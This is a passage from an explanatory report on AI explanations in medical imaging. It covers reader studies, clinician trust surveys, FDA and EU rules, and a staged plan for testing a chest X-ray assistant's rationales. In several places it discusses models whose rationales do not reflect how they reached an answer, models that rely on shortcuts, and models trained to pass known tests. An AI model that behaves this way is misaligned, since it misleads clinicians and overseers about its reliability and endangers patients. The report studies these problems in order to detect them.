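The numbers are percentage points of accuracy. Every kind of explanation increased both the gain and the loss. Written explanations increased them most, and had the best overall result because the classifier was right in 10 of every 12 cases. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of classifier accuracy, written explanations would do worse than bare predictions when the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time.

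Members of the public using the classifier also did not outperform the classifier alone. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, but the classifier alone was right 83.3% of the time. Complementary performance, as Fok and Weld describe it, requires people to recognise the model's errors, and these participants mostly didn't.

The wrong explanations rarely described features that weren't in the image. In one case the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson who checked the photograph might well have agreed with the description. It was arguably true, but it was poor evidence for the diagnosis.

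The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians could resist the AI's errors. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations.

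The physicians had little accuracy to lose because they were right only 11.5% of the time, so their resistance is less impressive than it sounds. They also missed much of the AI's benefit. It was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their own first choice was right in only about 33%.

The best evidence on radiologists comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave GPT-4's first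 diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed right diagnosis, right explanation | Followed right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

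Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. It may have helped compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with hardly any explanation (30.6%), so these figures provide no evidence that the reasoning itself exposed errors.

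Some of the advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In the cases where its output was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right.

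Radiologists accepted nearly all the correct diagnoses even when the explanation was wrong (94.0%, fifth column), which suggests that they weren't using the explanation to check the diagnosis. This does no harm if they recognised the diagnosis from the image, but it means that errors in the explanation, which could be the first sign that a model is unreliable, may go unreported. The chest imaging study from Seoul points to the opposite danger, that good explanations lead readers to accept wrong diagnoses.

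### Liking an explanation

Hospitals and developers often ask clinicians what they think of an explanation, because a survey is much cheaper than a reader study. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays that might accompany outlines of anatomy during pituitary surgery (*Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*). On a five-point scale, the surgeons rated maps of the model's certainty highest, with an average of 4.18, followed by certainty percentages at 4.08. A saliency map came last at 3.62.

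The researchers had drawn the displays in PowerPoint and an image editor, with invented values. Yet the surgeons rated the certainty percentage 4.38 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction was. A percentage can show that only if it is calibrated, and the surgeons could not have judged the calibration of an invented number from a single picture. The survey shows which designs surgeons would welcome, which is what Khan and colleagues wanted to learn, but it did not test whether any of them would improve an operation.

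Clinicians' trust in AI is also a poor measure of whether explanations make them more accurate. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024). Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and had mixed effects in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one of them, a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, annotations made non-radiologists more accurate without changing their trust in the AI or their confidence in their own diagnoses. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence without improving their accuracy.

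Clinicians may not notice how explanations affect their decisions. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy but not how useful they found the advice. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study also rated all three formats about equally helpful.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Some explanations reduced clinicians' trust when they accompanied wrong advice, so lower trust can be a good result.

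### When checking pays

Checking saves time only if it is quick and usually settles the matter. Let $r$ be the time needed to read the scan afresh, $c$ the time needed to check the explanation, and $s$ the share of cases that the check settles. The doctor always spends $c$, and in the remaining cases also has to read the scan, so checking is faster on average when

$$c + (1-s)\,r < r, \quad\text{or}\quad c < s\,r$$

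Marking a suspected finding can save more time when the finding is slow to locate but quick to check. Suppose a radiologist needs 120 seconds to find a small nodule in a CT scan, but only 10 to check a marked spot, and the check settles 80% of cases. The average time falls from 120 seconds to 34. For an effusion that a radiologist could find in 4 seconds and confirm in 2, with 60% of cases settled, the average falls only to 3.6 seconds. Radiologists usually have to check the rest of the scan for other findings anyway. In the head CT trial, correct AI advice with annotations saved 1.8 seconds per case compared with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

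A quick check is also worthless if wrong answers pass it as easily as right ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right after its explanation has passed:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time might give written reasons that seem sound for 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Reasons that seem sound would then raise the probability that an answer is right from 80% to only 83%. If the model instead marked a nodule, and the marked spot looked like a nodule for 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, a spot that looked like a nodule would raise the probability to 96%. GPT-4V's remark about the asymmetrical mole, like the written reasons in this example, adds little evidence that the diagnosis is right, because many harmless moles are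 asymmetrical too.

How likely a clinician is to accept a wrong explanation depends partly on what they already know. A dermatologist knows which asymmetrical moles to worry about, so will accept fewer wrong explanations than someone with less expertise, who often needs the model's help more.

Clinicians also have to use the explanations to check the model's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or looked to them to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of chemotherapy prescriptions by the same interviewers, explanations made clinicians more inclined to accept advice but didn't help them identify wrong recommendations.

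Asking clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's suggestion may help. When Xu and colleagues showed the suggestion first, both the public and the physicians did worse when it was wrong. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research that favours early advice, because suggestions did little for accuracy once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Both results make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. A hospital would then need to know how often its model is right before choosing the order.

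### What a successful check leaves out

Clinicians who check an explanation one claim at a time can miss faults that don't lie in any single claim. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* gave radiologists several kinds of explanation for a system that stages cancer by the extent of the tumour and its spread. One kind let them verify individual lesions and notice when the system had got one wrong, but didn't let them evaluate how it turned the lesions into a stage. Another exposed errors in the overall logic, but radiologists found it abstract and hard to use.

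A shortcut is harder still to detect. The hypothetical model that diagnoses effusions from chest drains always mentions the costophrenic angle. If a patient has a drain but no fluid left, the model will report that the angle is blunted, and a radiologist who checks will see that it is sharp and catch the error, as the checking view predicts. Checking can also catch a missed effusion, if the radiologist looks at the angle after the model answers "No".

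But every successful check makes the model appear able to assess the angle. A radiologist who isn't sure whether the angle is blunted may then treat the model's "Yes" as a second opinion. The "Yes" reflects only the drain, which the radiologist has already seen, so it gives no information about the angle in the cases where a second opinion would matter.

The explanations also give the hospital no warning that the model will fail elsewhere. *Mask of Truth* notes that models relying on shortcuts can seem more capable in testing than they are and then perform poorly on outside data. The drain-detecting model would not help radiologists find effusions at a hospital where most are untreated, and the rationales that colleagues at the first hospital had checked and approved would have given them no reason to expect this failure.

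Fok and Weld's argument covers only single decisions. Even a faithful explanation of one may not reveal a shortcut to a busy clinician, as happened with the bones highlighted in Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps. A developer has a better chance of noticing one, because a shortcut forms a pattern over many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking for features such as age or sex that have too much influence across a whole set of predictions, and comparing the main influences on right and wrong predictions, though it warns that these may overlap. They would overlap almost completely among the drain-detecting model's "Yes" answers, since the drain causes both the right and the wrong ones.

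## What should be tested before clinical use

Neither American nor European rules explicitly require a developer to show that a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Both focus on whether a device is safe and accurate and what its maker tells users. A hospital that wants this evidence has to request it from the developer or collect it itself.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The agency's final guidance on the exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and a set of slides from March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), lists the four conditions. To be exempt, software must

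1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals,
2. display, analyse or print medical information,
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A chest X-ray assistant analyses an image, so it fails the first condition and is a device however well it explains its output. The fourth condition, which resembles a legal demand for explanations, can't change that. One example in the slides illustrates the distinction. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, provided only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. It does intend to enforce them if the same software also reads the image to produce the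 findings. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because it analyses images.

Even where the fourth condition applies, it doesn't require explanations to be faithful. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient and anything that remains unknown. A doctor could read all of this without learning which feature of the case decided the output. The condition is closer to the checking view than to the causal view, because it is meant to let doctors use their own judgement.

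The FDA has not finished its general guidance on AI devices. It published a draft on lifecycle management and marketing submissions in January 2025, and this was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported the agency's plans. Finishing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026 and is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The FDA has already finalized a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans for model updates that a developer agrees with the agency in advance.

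For generative tools there is so far only a discussion paper, which the FDA (2026) released on 18 August. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists the ten elements the paper proposes to benchmark. Three relate to explanations. One is calibration, where false confidence would count as a safety failure. Another is communication, which includes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The third is robustness, which includes rewording the input, although a model that ignores the scan can easily pass that test. None of the ten covers whether an explanation reflects how the device reached its answer.

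An earlier FDA paper touched on this idea. It suggested that new qualitative methods could help describe a model's transparency and explainability, according to a summary by Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate. The proposals may still change, since the agency has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

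### The European rules

A chest X-ray assistant sold in the European Union has to satisfy two sets of rules. One is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which generally places software that provides information for diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent body assesses it before sale. The manufacturer has to show through a clinical evaluation that the device is safe and performs as intended.

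Article 7 of the regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading users by claiming that a device has properties it lacks. A company that advertised a rationale as the model's actual reasons would therefore need some evidence for that claim. American law likewise prohibits false or misleading labelling. These rules are probably the closest either system comes to requiring a test of faithfulness, and a company can avoid needing such evidence by not making the claim.

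The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow the device rules alone, but legislators rejected this, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Only devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in class I, may fall outside the high-risk category. Legislators did postpone the duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the changes. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates and notes a grace period for systems already on the market.

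Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, its overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. A strict reader could argue that a false explanation prevents correct interpretation, while others could say that accuracy figures and clear instructions are enough. Technical standards may settle the question, and the delay is meant to allow time for them, according to European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

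Articles 86 and 50(2) of the act add little here. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI, but it covers only systems on the stand-alone list, which would not normally include a chest X-ray assistant. Article 50(2) covers the marking of machine-generated content, including text, but a mark does not help the reader judge whether the text is true. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, Article 50(2) has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August.

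### What guidelines ask and companies disclose

Voluntary guidelines go further than the law. Under the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), which Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues updated in 2024, researchers who use explanation methods should describe them and say how they validated them. Researchers could do this by comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines, but that would measure whether the heat maps agree with the radiologists, not whether they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

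Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) wrote the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline for the first small studies of a system in live care. It covers how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, whether the advice changed their minds, and what errors occurred. The checking view depends on these facts, but they don't show whether the system's explanations reflect how it reached its advice.

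FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline by Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), comes closest to recommending a test of whether explanations reflect how a model reaches its diagnosis. Explainability is one of its six principles, and it recommends first measuring whether explanations are correct and then studying their effect on users. But "correct" could mean that an explanation matches what the scan shows or that it matches how the model used the scan. A developer who checked only the first could reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation.

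Companies have published little that would help a hospital judge an explanation. The FDA's public summaries of cleared devices typically focus on accuracy and sometimes include a reader study. In September 2026 the agency cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The tool detects and localises suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). Its marks show a radiologist where to look but don't establish what the model responded to there.

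The FDA has given breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale, to several AI tools that draft radiology reports. Cognita CXR received it in March 2026, reportedly as the first generative model in radiology to do so (Hall (2026), *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). By late June the agency had designated two devices that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, writes that the technology is challenging traditional ways of validating devices. Aidoc's planned tool would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter (2026), *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In November the FDA designated another system that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough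 Device Designation* (2026)).

Radiologists using Cognita improved their detection of certain findings by 16% to 65% and their average efficiency by 18%, according to the company's figures in AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. To judge the draft text, hospitals would also need to know what radiologists did when the draft was wrong.

"Transparency" can also mean that a model's training data can be traced. AuntMinnie's *HOPPR expands medical imaging AI portfolio with chest x-ray model* uses the word this way for a model that turns chest X-rays into text. Tracing the data is useful when something goes wrong, but it doesn't explain any single answer.

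### A staged assessment for one assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that reads chest X-rays and writes a short rationale before answering questions such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" Six stages of testing would cover the main ways it could mislead. Each stage supports one claim, and the hospital should set the stopping rule before it sees any results.

| Stage | Claim that a good result supports | Result that should stop deployment |
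|---|---|---|
| Image swaps | The answers depend on the scan | The swap specificity premium could be zero, overall or in an important group of patients |
| Edits to the rationale | Changing a given detail, such as the side, changes the answer | The answer usually ignores edits to a detail that affects treatment, and the product still presents the rationale as its reasons |
| Local calibration | "90%" is right about 90% of the time at this hospital | "Yes" or "No" answers remain well below their stated confidence after rescaling |
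| Reader study with wrong advice | Radiologists decide better with the rationale than with the answer alone | The rationale adds more errors on wrong advice than it prevents on right advice |
| Silent running | Serious errors are rare on live cases | Serious errors exceed the agreed limit, or the assistant answers when no image has arrived |
| Monitoring after updates | The new version still passes the earlier tests | Any earlier stopping rule applies to the new version |

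The first two stages need no live patients, and a developer can run them before a hospital is involved. Both stages should test the product as the hospital will use it, with the same prompt and the same patient information. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper takes this approach to benchmarking in general, with evaluation applied to the final device as configured rather than the foundation model inside it.

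Image-swap tests need enough cases in each important group. Suppose a model changes 50% of 400 correct answers when the image is swapped for one with the opposite label, and 25% of another 400 when the new image has the same label. The difference, or premium, is 25 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. If only 40 answers in each set come from patients without a chest drain, the margin for that group is about 20 points. A real premium of 15 points in this group could then easily be indistinguishable from zero, which matters because a model that relies on detecting drains would fail on these patients.

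Tests that edit the rationale should report results separately for each attribute, because an average can hide a failure on left-right edits. Samples have also been small. Bhowal and Mahanta's test of MedGemma had only 38 left-right edits, so its score had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 for 400 edits. The developer should also add a false statement to the referral letter and, when the model's answer follows that statement, check whether the rationale mentions it.

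A hospital usually can't rewrite the reasoning of a closed model, so it has to obtain these results from the company. American provider groups have likewise argued to the FDA that the makers of generative tools are best equipped to evaluate them and should be responsible for their safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

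If the model fails the second stage, the hospital could still use its answers and either turn off the rationales or present them as descriptions for the radiologist to check. Passing supports only a modest claim, because a rationale can influence the answer and still omit what mattered most.

### Local figures and realistic errors

Each hospital has to calibrate the model's confidence on its own patients because the share of patients with a disease differs between hospitals. In the earlier example of a hospital where 5% of patients have an effusion, the model's output was "Yes" for 14% of scans, and only about 32% of those outputs were correct. Collecting 200 "Yes" outputs there would take about 1,430 scans, and the margin of error on the 32% would still be about 6.5 percentage points either way. The hospital should rescale the confidence using one set of patients and check it on another.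 Emergency and outpatient scans probably need separate checks.

The reader study should compare radiologists working alone, with the assistant's answer only, and with both its answer and its rationale. Without the answer-only group, nobody can tell whether the rationale made a difference. Any wrong answers shown to the radiologists should be errors the assistant actually made, with the rationales it wrote for them, because errors invented by researchers may be easier or harder to spot.

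An assistant that is right 90% of the time would supply only a few errors in a study of normal size, so researchers have to include extra ones and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that the bare answer adds 5 points of accuracy when it is right and costs 20 when it is wrong, while the answer with a rationale adds 6 and costs 30. In a study where 30% of the advice is wrong, the two versions change accuracy by −2.5 and −4.8 points, and both look harmful. At the real error rate the changes are

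$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 30 = 2.4$$

The assistant is worth having, but its rationale adds nothing. This correction assumes that radiologists behave in the study as they would at work. Seeing an error in every third case may make them more suspicious than usual, and the study would then understate the harm.

### Silent running and the meaning of zero failures

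In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the assistant processes live cases but nobody involved in the patients' care sees its output. The FDA's discussion paper lists this as one of five ways to confirm a device's performance. According to Innolitics, the other four are tests on past cases, sessions with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which the paper would not require for every device.

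Running the assistant on live cases can expose failures that a curated test set leaves out, such as a side view sent in place of a frontal one, an image that fails to load, or an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name. Radiologists write their reports without seeing the assistant's draft, so the draft cannot be the reason the two agree.

A run without failures proves less than people tend to think. Suppose the hospital counts rationales that put a finding on the wrong side, and finds none in 300 cases. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this is the rate $p$ that would produce 300 clean cases 5% of the time:

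$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. At a hospital that reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year, that would be 500 rationales a year that name the wrong side. Zero failures in $n$ cases means the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in the first 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

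Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards $n$. To show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of effusions, the hospital needs 300 patients with an effusion and no misses among them. If 5% of patients have one, that means about 6,000 scans. The FDA has not settled how large such studies should be either. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 discussion questions in the paper, one of them about sample size.

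Radiologists don't see the model's rationales during silent running, so it can't show how they will respond to them. To find out, the hospital needs the reader study and then a cautious start in live use.

### After an update

Many assistants depend on a foundation model from another company, which may change it without consulting the hospital. The discussion paper includes a question about how device makers should handle such changes. Innolitics had earlier suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to detect them. Image swaps and rationale edits need few enough resources to make this realistic. The hospital or developer should keep the test cases private, because a public set can end up in a later model's training data.

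Versions should be compared case by case. If an update corrects 30 of 1,000 answers but gets 20 others wrong that were previously right, accuracy rises by one percentage point. Those 20 might all be small left-sided effusions, which the average would not show. The hospital should be able to return to the previous version while the new errors are investigated.

When radiologists edit the assistant's drafts, comparing the draft with the final report is a weak check, because any error the radiologist overlooks appears in both. A better check is to have a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the drafts. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, one member was also concerned that comparing drafts with final reports might not capture how a model keeps learning after release. The committee also discussed devices that work well at some sites and badly at others. Dr. Dreyer, answering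 its questions, suggested giving responsibilities to the organisations that deploy them, which would make hospitals responsible for this sort of monitoring.

### The case against requiring faithfulness tests

The business objection is that more requirements mean fewer tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The comments address regulation of generative devices in general, but the point applies to any extra test. If an assistant helped radiologists find two more serious conditions per 1,000 X-rays, a six-month delay at the hospital with 50,000 X-rays a year would mean 50 fewer were found.

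A delay of that length would be hard to justify for the rationales alone, and it would seldom be necessary. Swaps and edits mostly involve rerunning the software, though radiologists need some time to choose the cases and check the edits. A developer can do this work while collecting the accuracy data it needs anyway. The reader study is much more expensive, but it tests whether the product helps, which a hospital should want to know however much it cares about faithfulness. If the rationale tests aren't ready, the company can release the answers without rationales.

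Publishing the score for each attribute would let hospitals compare products before there is a pass mark, which could be set once there are enough results to base it on. Critics can object that nobody knows what score would be good enough, and human performance doesn't supply an obvious threshold, since the two radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' masking test differed so widely. But the same uncertainty surrounds accuracy. According to Digital Health Insights, deciding what counts as "good enough" is an unsolved problem in the FDA's paper, and the agency hasn't abandoned testing because of it.

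Passing a known test is also weaker evidence than passing a new one, because developers can train a model to pass the known test. Gurram and colleagues' MedScope-4B improved greatly on edited images but at first not at all on real ones, and a developer could train a model to follow edited rationales just as narrowly. Private test cases and new kinds of edits make this harder but don't rule it out.

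The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). Innolitics favours this, partly because the cost of evidence can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, and partly because monitoring detects failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for accuracy, which a hospital can measure as cases come in, but weaker for faithfulness. If a model relies on a shortcut that keeps producing right answers, ordinary monitoring won't reveal that its rationales are false. Detecting this requires deliberately changing the image or the rationale, which is cheapest to do before sale.

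A more fundamental objection from a defender of the validation view is that it is hard to say what further harm an unfaithful rationale does if the assistant is accurate in every important group, well calibrated, and helpful in a reader study that includes wrong advice. Testing patients without chest drains would expose a model that relies on the drains, whereas editing its rationale might not. The objection seems right for tools that show only an answer, and largely right for tools whose text is meant to be checked.

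The case for requiring only the reader study is weaker when a company presents the text as the model's reasons, because doctors may then use it to predict how the model will behave with other patients. A sensible rule would base the required tests on what the developer claims the text is. A developer that puts a rationale under the heading "Reasoning" would have to show that editing the rationale changes the model's answer. A developer that calls it a description to verify would need only the reader study.

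Companies could respond by changing only the heading. The discussion paper addresses a similar tactic. Innolitics reports that the agency still considers an instruction to be an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. Readers will probably take a sentence that begins "Yes, because" as a reason, whatever heading appears above it. The reader study could test this by having radiologists practise with the assistant, then asking them to predict its answer when the finding they have just read about is no longer in the image.
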